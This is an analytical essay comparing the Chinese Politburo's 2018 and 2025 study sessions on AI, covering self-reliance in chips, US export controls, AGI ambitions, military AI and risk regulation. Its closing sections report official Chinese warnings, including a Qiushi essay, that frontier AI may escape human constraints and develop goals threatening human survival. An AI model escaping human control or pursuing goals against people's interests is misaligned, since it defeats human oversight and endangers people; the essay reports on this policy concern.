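# The Chinese Politburo's 2018 and 2025 study sessions on artificial intelligence: what changed between them

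## What were the two sessions, and what can their published summaries show?

The Politburo of the Chinese Communist Party held collective study sessions on artificial intelligence on 31 October 2018 and 25 April 2025. General Secretary Xi Jinping heads the Politburo, which consists of about two dozen of the party's top leaders. At a collective study session, members usually hear a lecture on a single subject by an invited expert, discuss it, and listen to a speech by the general secretary. The state news agency Xinhua then publishes an official summary, which English-language analysts call a readout. The party does not release the lecture or the full speech with it, so each readout is the fullest public record of its session.

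In the seven years between the two readouts, the technology changed rapidly and the United States began to restrict China's purchases of advanced chips. Comparing the readouts is one way to see how the leadership's stated position on technology, risk and other countries changed. How much the comparison can show depends on what kind of event a study session is and how Xinhua reports it.

### How a study session works

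*High Politics in China*, a review of the Politburo's work in 2025 by the Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank, distinguishes study sessions from the Politburo's ordinary meetings. Members use ordinary meetings, generally held once a month, to discuss policy proposals and progress on earlier decisions, while for a study session they bring in an expert on one issue. Hu Jintao, Xi's predecessor, set up the format soon after he became general secretary in 2002 and used it to consolidate his power and promote his policies, according to an anonymous contributor to ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and politics. A session lasts about two hours, and the lecture usually takes up most of it.

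The Politburo holds few study sessions. People's Daily Online's *二十届中央政治局集体学习*, the party newspaper's list of the current Politburo's sessions, shows nine in 2023, eight in 2024 and only five in 2025. Their subjects include World Trade Organization rules, employment, religion and the history of China's borderlands. *Politburo holds a second AI study session after seven years* (2025), by the consultancy Trivium China, describes AI as the only science and technology subject to have had two sessions.

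The subject follows the general secretary's priorities. Party officials then choose an expert and work with them on the lecture until it fits those priorities. According to ChinaTalk's contributor, a professor who lectured on historical materialism in 2013 said he prepared for more than three months, and there can be as many as three rehearsals. The Politburo usually, but not always, invites an outside lecturer. *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), published in translation by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), includes a comment by its translators that the Politburo "always" invites one, but the People's Daily list shows that only Politburo members spoke at four of the current Politburo's sessions. Under Xi, lecturers have also increasingly come from inside the party and the state. In June 2024, for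 example, a senior official of the party's personnel department lectured on party discipline. The organisers chose a university professor for each of the AI sessions.

DigiChina's *Translation* (2018) introduces its English version of the 2018 readout by quoting a 2007 account of the study sessions by the scholar Yiyi Lu. Lu wrote that, besides providing expert instruction, the sessions can send signals to lower officials, build agreement among the leaders, help carry out policy, and improve the leaders' image. The long preparation suggests that instruction is not the main purpose. A lecture that party officials have vetted and rehearsed is unlikely to present the general secretary with an unwelcome view, though the other members may still learn a good deal from it.

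### The sessions of 2018 and 2025

| | 2018 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 31 October 2018 | 25 April 2025 |
| Number in the series | 9th session of the 19th Central Committee's Politburo | 20th session of the 20th Central Committee's Politburo |
| Official subject | The current status and trends of AI development | Strengthening the development and supervision of AI |
| Lecturer | Gao Wen, Peking University | Zheng Nanning, Xi'an Jiaotong University |

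The session numbering restarts with each Central Committee, the larger party body that elects the Politburo every five years. "Supervision" in the 2025 subject translates 监管, which other translators render as "regulation". The official subject in 2018 had no equivalent word, although Xi did speak about laws and risks at the session.

The 2018 session followed the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which the State Council, China's cabinet, had issued in July 2017. Under the plan, China was to draw level with the leading countries in AI by 2020, lead the world in some areas of AI by 2025, and be the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The plan also had a timetable for laws, ethical norms and methods of assessing safety, so regulation was already part of Chinese AI policy before the Politburo first studied the subject. ChinaTalk's contributor supposes that the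 session served to settle how officials should interpret the plan and carry it out. The choice of lecturer fits that reading, since Gao sat on the committee that the government had formed earlier in 2018 to advise on putting the plan into effect.

Relations with the United States were worsening at the same time. A tariff war had begun in July 2018. In April the US government had barred ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecommunications equipment, from buying American components, and the company had to halt most of its business until Washington lifted the ban that summer. Chinese leaders had a recent example of how dependence on foreign chips could hurt a Chinese company, four years before the United States imposed broad export controls on chips for AI.

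Those controls came in October 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT the following month. Washington tightened the rules in 2023 and again in 2024. Then, in December 2024 and January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek published models that came close to the best American ones. Trivium China credits DeepSeek's success with moving AI to the top of China's technology agenda. ChinaTalk's contributor also calls DeepSeek the obvious reason for the 2025 session, and points out that a few months of preparation starting in January would end in April. The same writer says the session may also have been meant to brief officials on several newly announced funding programmes.

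The trade conflict is another possible explanation. On the day of the AI session, the Politburo also held an ordinary meeting on the economy, a few weeks after the United States announced sweeping "reciprocal" tariffs in early April. But the shared date is weak evidence of a link, because study sessions typically take place in the afternoon after a full Politburo meeting, whatever the two subjects are. If preparation usually takes about three months, party officials had chosen AI as the topic before the tariff announcement. The tariffs could still have affected the wording of Xi's speech, which he or his staff could revise until the last moment.

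### The two lecturers

Gao Wen is a computer scientist known for his work on video coding. He is a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering and directs Peng Cheng Laboratory, a research institute in Shenzhen with military ties. In 2021 he co-wrote a paper on technical countermeasures to the security risks of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people at most kinds of mental work.

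Zheng Nanning works on computer vision and pattern recognition, and has moved increasingly into robotics and industrial automation. He is a former president of his university, where he helped found one of China's first undergraduate degrees in AI. He has called AI a double-edged sword, noted that people have used technology to cause disasters, and asked for help from philosophy, law and the humanities in dealing with the dangers.

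ChinaTalk's contributor concludes from such records that Xi's chosen experts are more like Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, pioneers of deep learning who warn of catastrophe from AI, than Yann LeCun, a third pioneer who thinks such fears are misplaced. That seems too strong. Gao's paper appeared three years after his lecture, so it cannot show what he told the Politburo in 2018. Zheng's remarks are general, and many senior scientists would say similar things. He has also said that the last of the field's three great challenges is to give machines self-awareness, emotions and the ability to reflect on their own behaviour. He presents this as a goal for researchers, whereas Bengio or Hinton would more likely see a hazard. The same ChinaTalk article argues that the organisers want a lecturer who will deliver what Xi expects. If so, the safest inference is that having spoken publicly about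 the risks of AI did not disqualify either man.

### Later sessions

No third session on AI is known as of early December 2026. The People's Daily list, which runs to the 25th session on 28 April 2026, includes only one session on AI. Some later sessions touched on related topics. In November 2025 the Politburo studied the governance of cyberspace, and Xi described AI and big data as both a challenge and a source of new tools, according to the Takshashila Institution's summary. In January 2026 it studied "future industries", the party's term for sectors it expects to grow out of new technology. The 27th session, on 30 July 2026, was about modernising the armed forces, and Xi called for greater military use of unmanned intelligent technologies, as Xinhua's *Xi Focus* (2026) reported.

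The 26th session is missing from the session records at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, which skip from the 25th to the 27th, and from the People's Daily list, which ends before the 26th. These lists therefore cannot rule out that the 26th session was devoted to AI, though an AI session in the early summer of 2026 would probably have drawn quick foreign commentary, as the 2025 session did.

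### Readouts as evidence

The two readouts consist almost entirely of paraphrases of Xi's speech, introduced by verbs such as "stressed" and "pointed out". The lecture and the discussion get one sentence each. The sentence on the discussion says that the members listened carefully to the explanation and discussed the question. Almost the same sentence appears beside nearly every session with an invited lecturer on the People's Daily list, whether the subject was trade rules or disaster relief, so it doesn't show what anyone asked or whether anyone disagreed. A readout is therefore evidence of the position Xi wanted officials and the public to hear, but it is poor evidence of what the other members think and only indirect evidence of what Xi privately believes.

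In English translation, the 2018 readout is well over 50% longer than the 2025 one, and much of the extra text covers uses of AI in medicine, schools, transport, elderly care and city management. A topic from 2018 may therefore be missing in 2025 only because the summary is shorter. An addition in 2025 is stronger evidence of a change, because it was included despite the shorter length. A change of emphasis within a sentence that both readouts share can also be better evidence than a missing paragraph, because length is less likely to explain it.

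Relying on English reports is another source of error. DigiChina's editors noted in 2018 that official media gave considerably less detail in English than in Chinese, as often happens. Xinhua's English report on the military session of July 2026 still left out a paragraph on cooperation between the armed forces and civilian authorities that appears in the agency's Chinese report, *习近平在中共中央政治局第二十七次集体学习时强调* (2026).

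Unofficial translations need checking too. The newsletter Sinocism, which covers Chinese politics, printed the 2025 readout in Chinese alongside an English version. In the Chinese, Xi concedes that China still has weak points in basic theory and core technology. CSET's translation lacks this admission, one of the frankest in the text. Translators also differ over single words. The Chinese 安全 can mean either "safe" or "secure". DigiChina chose "secure" for the standard that AI should meet in 2018, while Sinocism and CSET chose "safe" and "safety" in 2025, so a reader with only the English could mistake the difference for a change in policy.

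The summaries also don't show when the party adopted an idea. ChinaTalk's contributor argues that study sessions typically consolidate and broadcast the leader's view of a developing policy and seldom introduce a new one. For example, the party's Central Committee had already called in July 2024 for a system to supervise AI safety, nine months before the 2025 session took up the subject. An idea's appearance in the 2025 readout therefore shows only that Xi had endorsed it by that April. Any claim that the leadership changed its mind between the sessions has to consider the documents issued in between.

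The wording still matters because lower-level officials cite the readouts as authority for their own actions. When the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology issued guidance in 2021 on blockchain, the record-keeping technology behind cryptocurrencies, it quoted a 2019 Politburo study session. ChinaTalk's contributor also cites a July 2023 session on military governance that preceded the removal of nine generals that December, though the only link there is timing.

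## Did the economic aim move from catching up to self-reliance?

According to the full readouts, Xi spoke at both sessions of catching up with the leading countries in AI and of doing without their technology. The change was therefore smaller than it seems from Xinhua's headlines alone, which give the impression that China replaced the first aim with the second. The 2025 headline began with self-reliance, while the 2018 headline called for stronger leadership, good planning, clear tasks and a solid foundation, and did not mention self-reliance.

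| Where the theme appears | Technology and industry |
|---|---|
| Both readouts | Weakness in basic research and core technology; strength in data and market size; training of talent; joining research to industry |
| Only 2018 | Scientists entering the "no man's land" of research; a long list of uses, including health care, elder care, city management and public security |
| Only 2025 | High-end chips and foundational software by name; an independent and controllable system of hardware and software; the whole-of-nation system; planned computing power; government procurement; AI for scientific research |

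Foundational software means the operating systems, compilers and programming frameworks that other programs need in order to run.

### What stayed the same

Xi's 2018 aim is better described as leading than as catching up. He wanted China in the "front ranks" of AI theory and on the "high ground" of core technology. The 2025 speech is, if anything, more about catching up. In it, Xi said that China's overall strength in AI had made a leap, then told officials to face the remaining gaps and redouble their efforts.

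The other slogan in the 2025 headline, "application-oriented", also had a precedent in 2018, when Xi asked for technology "guided by demand and driven by the market". In 2025 he wanted companies to lead an innovation system that also included universities, research institutes and users.

Most of what appears only in the 2018 readout concerns daily life and public administration. Xi's list of uses included schools, hospitals, sport, housing, domestic service, government decision-making, policing and the environment. In 2025 he talked instead about upgrading traditional industries and opening up new ones. This may be only because the 2025 readout is much shorter. The government hadn't lost interest in the other uses. Four months later the State Council issued its "AI+" plan, which covered consumption and public administration as well as science and industry, according to *AGI Has Quietly Become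 Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (Matthew Johnson, 2025), published by the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute.

The "no man's land" passage also matters less than its vivid wording suggests. In 2018 Xi urged scientists to "bravely charge" into unexplored territory and make disruptive breakthroughs in theories, methods, tools and systems. In 2025 he again asked for breakthroughs in theory, methods and tools. The new aim in 2025 was for AI to change how researchers work and speed up discoveries in every field.

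### Self-reliance before 2025

The 2018 readout plainly calls for self-reliance. Xi wanted critical and core AI technologies "firmly grasped in our own hands". At least one foreign reader, Bill Bishop (2018), noticed this on the day of the session, writing in *Politburo signals more support for economy; Politburo study session on AI*, an issue of his newsletter Sinocism, that Xi wanted China to develop its own core technologies and become self-reliant in AI.

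The worry was already specific that October, when Tan Tieniu, a computer vision researcher and deputy secretary-general of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, lectured the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, China's national legislature. *Read What Top Chinese Officials Are Hearing About AI Competition and Policy* (Tan, 2018) gives his text at length. He summed up China's position as promising but with gaps that were "not small".

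He gave his audience figures:

- China had 1,040 AI companies, second to the 2,039 in the United States.
- China published more AI papers than any other country but ranked 34th in how often other researchers cited them, after adjustment for field.
- In a count of high-quality papers on frontier topics, the United States had 1,325 and China 248.
- A market research firm had ranked more than 100 companies that made AI chips, and none of the top ten was Chinese.

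Some of these measures are crude. Tan also cited LinkedIn figures showing over 850,000 AI professionals in the United States and just over 50,000 in China, a gap that partly reflects how few Chinese engineers used LinkedIn. The chip ranking and the citation figures are stronger evidence of the weakness that Xi described in general terms.

Tan's remedy was an "independent and controllable" innovation ecosystem. He called the American ban on sales to ZTE a disaster that China must not let happen again, and took it as a warning against relying on imports for key electronic parts, advanced chips and foundational software. In 2025 Xi named two core technologies, chips and foundational software, and he also used "independent and controllable" to describe the system he wanted China to build.

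Tan, a senior scientist, put these ideas to the country's leading legislators in 2018, in almost the same words that Xi used seven years later. China therefore adopted self-reliance in AI before 2025. Tan's lecture does not show what Gao Wen told the Politburo.

Self-reliance did become more prominent. In 2018 it took up one clause in the middle of a long paragraph on research. By 2025 it was in the headline and the opening sentence, and Xi had become much more specific about what China lacked. The 2018 readout tells officials to work on core technologies but names no components. The 2025 readout puts chips and foundational software first and says the parts must work together as one Chinese system.

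Xi also said more about how to reach this goal, calling for use of the "new whole-of-nation system", under which the state mobilises resources for chosen technologies but relies heavily on companies and markets to develop them. In DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of specialists' comments on the 2025 session, independent researcher Kristy Loke describes the system as strong government support combined with an acceptance that the market is better at producing breakthroughs. In Johnson's account, the state builds computing centres, funds research and sets standards, while companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance turn the results into products on a large scale. Both descriptions leave some of the work to the market, but they differ on how much.

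The whole-of-nation system also predates 2025. Loke says that the session confirmed Xi's commitment to it and that DeepSeek's success had not led him to change course. Government procurement and planned computing power fit the same approach. State buyers can be reliable customers for Chinese chipmakers while their chips are still worse than foreign ones, and planning can direct scarce computing power to where officials think it is most useful.

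### Export controls and the chip bottleneck

The obvious explanation for the new emphasis on chips is that the United States restricted China's access to them between the two sessions. The legal basis for the restrictions is the Export Control Reform Act, which President Trump signed on 13 August 2018, shortly before the first session (Bureau of Industry and Security [BIS], *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates*, 2026). In May 2019 BIS, the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, restricted sales to Huawei, a telecommunications equipment maker that designs its own chips.

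The broad controls on AI chips and chip-making equipment followed in October 2022, and Washington tightened them in 2023 and 2024. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have sorted countries into tiers and set licence requirements for advanced chips by tier. Its main requirements had not taken effect when the Politburo met that April. The same month, Washington began to require a licence to export the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market to comply with the earlier limits.

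Neither readout mentions sanctions, export controls or the United States, so any link between the controls and Xi's wording is an inference. Paul Triolo, of the Asia Society's Center for China Analysis, argues for one in the DigiChina collection, calling the passage on chips and software a "direct response" to the threat that Chinese leaders probably see in falling behind. He thinks they believed the United States meant to reach human-level AI first and use it to gain a decisive advantage over China. He also thinks they expected the AI Diffusion Rule to cut China off from AI development elsewhere and give Washington a veto over where others could build advanced systems.

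The wording partly supports Triolo. Tan had listed many gaps, including citations, talent and technical standards, while Xi singled out high-end chips, which Washington had restricted. But Tan had identified chips and foundational software as the danger four years before the broad controls, when his only evidence was the ZTE ban. The controls more likely made an existing worry urgent than created it.

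Others see the trade war as part of the cause. The Jamestown Foundation's *Stabilization and ‘Struggle’* links the session to the ordinary Politburo meeting held the same day, which described relations with other economies as a "struggle" over trade and called for planning against external shocks. The shared date is weak evidence of a connection, but a domestic supply of chips would help China withstand the kind of pressure the Politburo discussed.

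Beijing's behaviour since then is better evidence of how much self-reliance matters to it than the wording of either readout. In April 2025, Sinocism predicted that China and the United States would build separate AI systems however far Washington relaxed its controls. The Trump administration then relaxed some of them. It announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. In January 2026 it began to consider licences for Nvidia's H200, a much more powerful chip than the H20, and it later approved sales to ten Chinese companies.

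Beijing responded by restricting imports of the H200. By November 2026 around 600,000 of the chips were in Hong Kong because the Chinese government had withheld approval for large-scale imports, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report. Nvidia said that month that it had stopped shipping the chips to China, without explaining why. The policy has exceptions, and several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 chips. The restrictions also hold back Chinese companies, which need more computing power than they have. Beijing is probably serious about self-reliance, since it is turning away chips it could buy, although it may also be withholding purchases as a bargaining counter.

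Meanwhile Washington has tightened other controls. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 closes a loophole that let Chinese companies avoid the chip restrictions by renting computing power from data centres abroad. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that suppliers now need a licence for advanced chips if they know that a data centre will provide large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China. Data centres that already do so have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences for most sales of such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, and formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule.

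In September 2025 BIS extended its restrictions on blacklisted companies to their affiliates, but it suspended the change that November. The suspension now runs until 10 January 2027. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on the day the data-centre rule took effect, but they did not resolve the disputes over AI chips and export controls (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

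### Adoption or human-level AI?

Specialists disagree about what China wants the chips for. Loke thinks the 2025 session shows that Chinese leaders believe they can win the competition with the United States by spreading AI through the economy, without racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). She connects the session with a principle Xi introduced in 2020, that economic needs should guide research. She also notes that after ChatGPT appeared, the government worked on market reforms and wider access to computing power and data rather than putting its main resources into a few chosen AGI companies.

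Johanna Costigan of the Paulson Institute, an American research organisation, sees more room for AGI in Chinese policy. She starts from Xi's call for AI to lead a "paradigm shift" in scientific research, a term that AI researchers abroad often use for leaps in capability. She argues that Chinese policymakers tacitly support AGI as long as it is economically useful and has basic safety mechanisms. The phrase is weak evidence for this, because Xi applied it to the way scientists work, and Costigan herself found the *People's Daily* using it for everything from human wisdom to the upgrading of old industries. Her conclusion is also compatible with Loke's, since a government can welcome AGI without organising its policy around a race to reach it.

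Johnson goes further and calls AGI a top-priority project of the party. He traces it from a reference to "general artificial intelligence" models in the 2017 AI plan, through the "no man's land" speech, to 2025, when he thinks Xi tacitly endorsed AGI as attainable. Much of his evidence comes from outside the Politburo. The Beijing city government backed an institute for general AI in 2020 and promised in 2023 to explore "new paths" towards it. Shanghai announced its own programme four days before the 2025 session. Johnson does not see adoption and AGI as competing goals, because he thinks Beijing expects each to help the other. Wide use of AI would bring growth and public support, and frontier research would give China control of the technology.

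He is right that a government can pursue both, and the local programmes show real official interest in general AI. They are weaker evidence of a national race, because the competitions he cites in Inner Mongolia and Anhui were for *applications* of general AI, which fits Loke's reading at least as well as his own.

The readouts give his stronger claim little support, since neither mentions AGI. Helen Toner, of Georgetown's CSET, notes that the 2025 text also leaves out large language models, reasoning models and AI agents, which most people in the field then saw as the route to AGI. Tan had told legislators in 2018 that human-level intelligence was the "grand ultimate goal" of AI but still a long way off, and blamed several past slumps in the field on unrealistic targets. The two speeches suggest a distant ambition of that kind more than a race. Beijing's restrictions on the H200 are also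 evidence against a race, since a government determined to reach AGI first would have a strong reason to let its companies buy every powerful chip they could.

### Military use

Neither AI readout mentions the armed forces. In 2018 Xi mentioned national security and the use of AI in public security, which in China means mainly policing, but he said nothing about weapons or war. The omission is weak evidence that the leadership lacked interest in military AI. In his lecture that month, Tan said the leading military powers were competing to develop intelligent weapons, and he recommended an innovation system that would bring together the military, government, industry and universities.

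Xi addressed military AI directly at the July 2026 session on the armed forces, where the lecturer came from the strategic planning office of the Central Military Commission, the party body that commands the military. Xi said that the ability to fight was the test of military modernisation. He called for wider use of unmanned intelligent technology and the gradual construction of an "intelligentised" military system, Xinhua reported. The party may simply keep military AI for sessions about the military, though leaving it out of the AI readouts also makes it easier to present China's AI programme abroad as peaceful.

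Xi may have accepted one limit on military AI since then. After the Shenzhen meeting, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Xi and Trump had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

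## How much did the language on risk and regulation change?

At both sessions Xi asked for laws, ethical rules and AI that is safe, reliable and controllable. In 2025 he described the risks in stronger terms, told officials to write the rules faster, and listed the systems they should build to detect and handle problems. He did not name a specific danger at either session, and most of what he added in 2025 had already appeared in less prominent official documents.

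### The two passages side by side

The quotations in this table come from DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Calls for ‘Healthy Development’ of AI* (2018) and from CSET's translation of the 2025 readout.

| Point | 2018 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| The risks | "potential risks in the development of AI" | "unprecedented risks and challenges" |
| What officials should do about them | Analyse and prevent them | Build systems for technology monitoring, early warning and emergency response |
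| What needs protecting | The interests of the people and national security | Not stated |
| Research | Study legal, ethical and social issues, using several disciplines | Understand the trends and laws of AI development |
| Rules | "Establish and improve" laws, institutions and ethical principles | "Speed up" work on laws, policies, specifications for applications and ethical criteria |
| Standard for AI | Safe (or secure), reliable and controllable | The same |

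The strongest new word is "unprecedented", which CSET uses for both the opportunities and the risks. The bilingual version in CSIS's *At the 20th collective study session of the CCP Politburo* shows that Xi used two different expressions. He called the opportunities 前所未有 ("never existed before") and the risks 前所未遇 ("never encountered before"). The second expression stresses inexperience and does not rank AI above other dangers. Xi also mentioned the opportunities first.

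In 2025, regulation also became part of the session's official subject. Xinhua's *Xi urges promoting healthy and orderly development of AI* (2025) gives that subject in English as strengthening "the development and regulation" of AI. In the headlines, Xi's call for "healthy development" in 2018 became a call for "healthy and orderly development" in 2025.

The 2025 readout leaves out both Xi's 2018 statement that the purpose of managing risk was to protect the people and national security and his call for research on legal and social questions. The readout is shorter, which may explain both omissions. By 2025 the government had also spent several years writing rules for AI, so a call to study the legal issues would have been out of date.

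### What a word count can show

| Text | Passage on risk | Whole readout | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI session, 2018 (English) | 75 words | about 1,230 words | 6% |
| AI session, 2025 (English) | 74 words | about 720 words | 10% |
| AI session, 2025 (Chinese) | 96 characters | about 930 characters | 10% |
| Future industries session, January 2026 (Chinese) | 35 characters | about 840 characters | 4% |

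The passage on risk made up a larger share of the readout in 2025 than in 2018 because the rest of the readout shrank by more than two-fifths. The passage itself did not grow. It had 74 words in 2025, and would have had about 44 if it had kept its 2018 share. Xinhua also gave it its own paragraph in 2025. In 2018 it came near the end of a long paragraph on public services, between the uses of AI in government and an instruction to officials to study science.

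The 2025 share is the same in Chinese as in English, so it does not result from CSET's style of translation. The raw word counts are less reliable. CSIS's translation of the same 2025 paragraph has 64 words, ten fewer than CSET's, so a one-word difference between 2018 and 2025 is not meaningful. The result also depends on which sentences count as being about risk. Including Xi's call elsewhere in the 2025 speech for better regulatory mechanisms would raise the share slightly.

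Such a count measures how prominently Xinhua featured the subject, but it cannot show how much of Xi's unpublished speech was about risk or how worried he was.

### Is a passage on risk routine?

Party speeches on technology often include a sentence about safety, so the 2025 paragraph might be standard language that Xi would use for any new industry. This can be checked against the January 2026 session on future industries, which had the same Politburo, a similar subject and a readout of almost the same length.

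Xi did mention risk there, telling officials to balance development and security, find effective ways to regulate, and "guard against related risks", according to CSIS's *At the 24th collective study session of the CCP Politburo*. He wanted rules that gave industry room while keeping it well managed. But he did not call the risks unprecedented, ask for faster lawmaking or mention monitoring and emergency systems. The passage makes up only about 7% of the readout, even including the preceding sentence on the need for a sound system of governance.

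The 2025 paragraph on AI therefore went beyond the standard sentence, as did the 2018 passage, which referred to national security, ethics and controllable systems. Xi was already treating AI as a technology with special risks in 2018. But one later session is a small sample, and a session on a technology with well-known dangers, such as nuclear power, would be a harder test.

### Where the 2025 wording came from

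Several ideas in the 2025 paragraph had appeared in official documents over the previous four years. In September 2021 a government expert committee published AI ethics guidelines that gave people the right to stop an AI system at any time and required that AI always remain under human control. The guidelines carried no penalties.

Binding rules on generative AI, the technology behind chatbots and image generators, took effect in August 2023. Companies that offer such services to the public must uphold "core socialist values", and services capable of influencing public opinion must undergo a security assessment. The rules deal mainly with the content a system produces, and much less with whether its developers can control it.

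The Central Committee's July 2024 call for AI safety oversight came from its Third Plenum, a meeting devoted to economic reform. The government then revised its National Emergency Response Plan in February 2025. Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, trace this history in DigiChina's *Xi's Message to the Politburo on AI*. They say that Xi's exact wording on monitoring, warning and response systems was new in April 2025, but that similar mechanisms had already appeared in both the 2021 guidelines and the 2025 emergency plan.

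ChinaTalk's contributor suggests a different source. In February 2025, the China AI Safety and Development Association, a new body that represents China in international work on AI safety, handed out documents at the Paris AI summit. One of its aims was to set early-warning thresholds for AI systems that might pose catastrophic or existential risks. The contributor thinks Xi's speech echoes this aim, and concludes that top party leaders had listened to scientists and scholars worried about such risks, including the computer scientist Andrew Yao and the policy scholar Xue Lan.

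The shared wording is weak evidence for that conclusion. Monitoring, early warning and emergency response are standard terms in Chinese disaster management, and a 2007 law uses them for floods, epidemics and industrial accidents. Xi could have borrowed the phrase from that field without having existential risk in mind. But both explanations could be true. Xue is also an expert on emergency management and lectured the Politburo on it in 2019, so he may have helped bring its terms into AI policy.

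### Three readings by specialists

Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace gave the 2025 paragraph the most weight. In the DigiChina collection, he called it Xi's "most direct acknowledgment of AI safety concerns to date". He thought the concrete instructions signalled imminent regulation and the new safety association was gaining real influence, though he described China's AI safety movement as still in the minority.

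Wagner and Zhou agree that the language was new, because Chinese leaders had never before called AI risks unprecedented and high-level documents usually contain a sentence or two on safety, not a paragraph. But they conclude that Xi amplified China's existing policy without changing its direction. They also doubt that his call for faster rules would make much difference, because the agencies that write technical standards already had detailed work plans.

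Helen Toner, by contrast, was struck by how little had changed. Xi acknowledged AI's rapid progress but described its challenges much as earlier party statements had. She thinks choosing Zheng Nanning as lecturer also suggests that the Politburo was not especially interested in the newest systems. She does not conclude that officials were unaware of them, since Chinese agencies were busy writing standards for generative AI. The leaders may not have wanted to focus on these issues in a public text.

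Singer is describing the tone of the passage and Toner its subject matter, so their readings conflict less than they seem to. The sharper disagreement is over what Xi was worried about. Wagner and Zhou point out that Chinese regulations deal mainly with political content, privacy and bias, while the country's standards bodies and national security experts increasingly discuss existential threats. They consider it plausible, though unconfirmed, that the Politburo discussed the dangers of the most advanced systems. The readout fits that interpretation, but it fits a discussion of fraud, job losses and politically unwelcome chatbot output equally well.

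Based on the text alone, Wagner and Zhou's view is the best supported. Xi kept the 2018 standard unchanged, took up mechanisms that officials had already proposed, and backed them with his authority. Whether Singer was right to predict imminent regulation depends on what the government did next.

### Rules and legislation since April 2025

China had no comprehensive AI law at the time of the 2025 session, and still had none in November 2026. The State Council included a draft AI law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 but dropped it from the 2025 plan, which it published the month after Xi told officials to speed up AI legislation. China Daily's *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026), an interview with two legal scholars published in July, said in its introduction that China intended to accelerate its AI legislation.

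The news outlet Caixin reported that the national planning agency made the same promise on 3 November 2026, this time for a "basic and comprehensive" law. Three days later, the legislature's Standing Committee ended a session at which it passed laws on cross-border corruption, public-interest litigation and activities in Antarctica. The only AI measure reported in People's Daily's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) was the committee's ratification of the agreement that set up WAICO, an international organisation.

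China has adopted narrower rules more quickly. A regulation that agencies issued the month before the 2025 Politburo session has required companies to label AI-generated content since September 2025. In October 2025 the legislature added an article on AI to the Cybersecurity Law, effective January 2026. The article commits the state to supporting research and computing infrastructure, improving ethical norms, and strengthening risk monitoring and safety supervision. This gives part of Xi's 2025 language a basis in law, but the article is a general statement of policy and does not specify what tests a company must run or when it must withhold a model.

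Officials have addressed loss of control more directly in non-binding guidance. Thorbecke's *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026) cites a warning in the latest version of the government's AI safety framework that AI may show a "self-accelerating trend". The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that Chinese policymakers have been preparing for some of the dangers that Anthropic researchers describe.

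Singer was therefore right that more regulation would follow, but much of it was already under way. Wagner and Zhou's doubts about how quickly it would come have proved more accurate, at least for the comprehensive law.

### What Xi said next

The November 2025 session on the internet shows that Xi does not consider all AI risks equally serious. It covered online content, the main concern of China's binding AI rules. The introduction to CSET's *At the 23rd Collective Study Session of the Chinese Communist Party* (2025) concludes that Xi seemed to see AI more as an aid to the party's control of the internet than as a threat to it. If so, the "unprecedented" risks of April 2025 probably did not concern censorship alone, though Xi could have become more confident between the two sessions.

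Xi returned to AI risk on 17 July 2026, in a speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Xinhua published the speech in full, so it is better evidence of his position than either readout. The official English text in Xi (2026), *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, repeats the 2025 list of laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response. Beyond that list, Xi called on countries to prevent malicious use and ensure that AI is "always under human control". He also asked how people should get along with "thinking machines".

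The reference to human control is more specific than the old standard, "controllable", which leaves open who has control. In Chinese technology policy, a similar word often means freedom from foreign suppliers. In Shanghai, Xi clearly meant human control over machines. He also distinguished between two kinds of risk, "inherent and secondary" in the official translation and "endogenous and derivative" in ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*. The first arises within the AI system itself and the second from its effects or use.

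ChinaTalk concludes that Xi had raised technical AI safety to the highest policy agenda. He did give it his personal authority, but the phrase about human control had appeared in the 2021 ethics guidelines almost five years earlier, and safety was only one of four points in a speech to an international audience. Safety received less attention at home. Xinhua's report on the Politburo's 30 July discussion of the economy included a single clause on improving AI governance, immediately after instructions to apply AI more widely and develop an "intelligent economy".

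### The *Qiushi* essay

The most explicit warning appeared on 16 November 2026 in *Qiushi*, the party's official theory journal, in an essay on the problems of governing AI globally signed Qing Yuan. Qing Yuan wrote that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals that differ from what humans expect and might threaten human survival.

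Neither Politburo readout contains anything comparable. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called the *Qiushi* sentence the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. It also notes that some Chinese readers take the term for "intelligence explosion" more loosely to mean a burst of progress, and that others may see the essay as the journal's own view. But the *Qiushi* website published the sentence again in a shorter piece on 27 November, so its inclusion was not a mistake.

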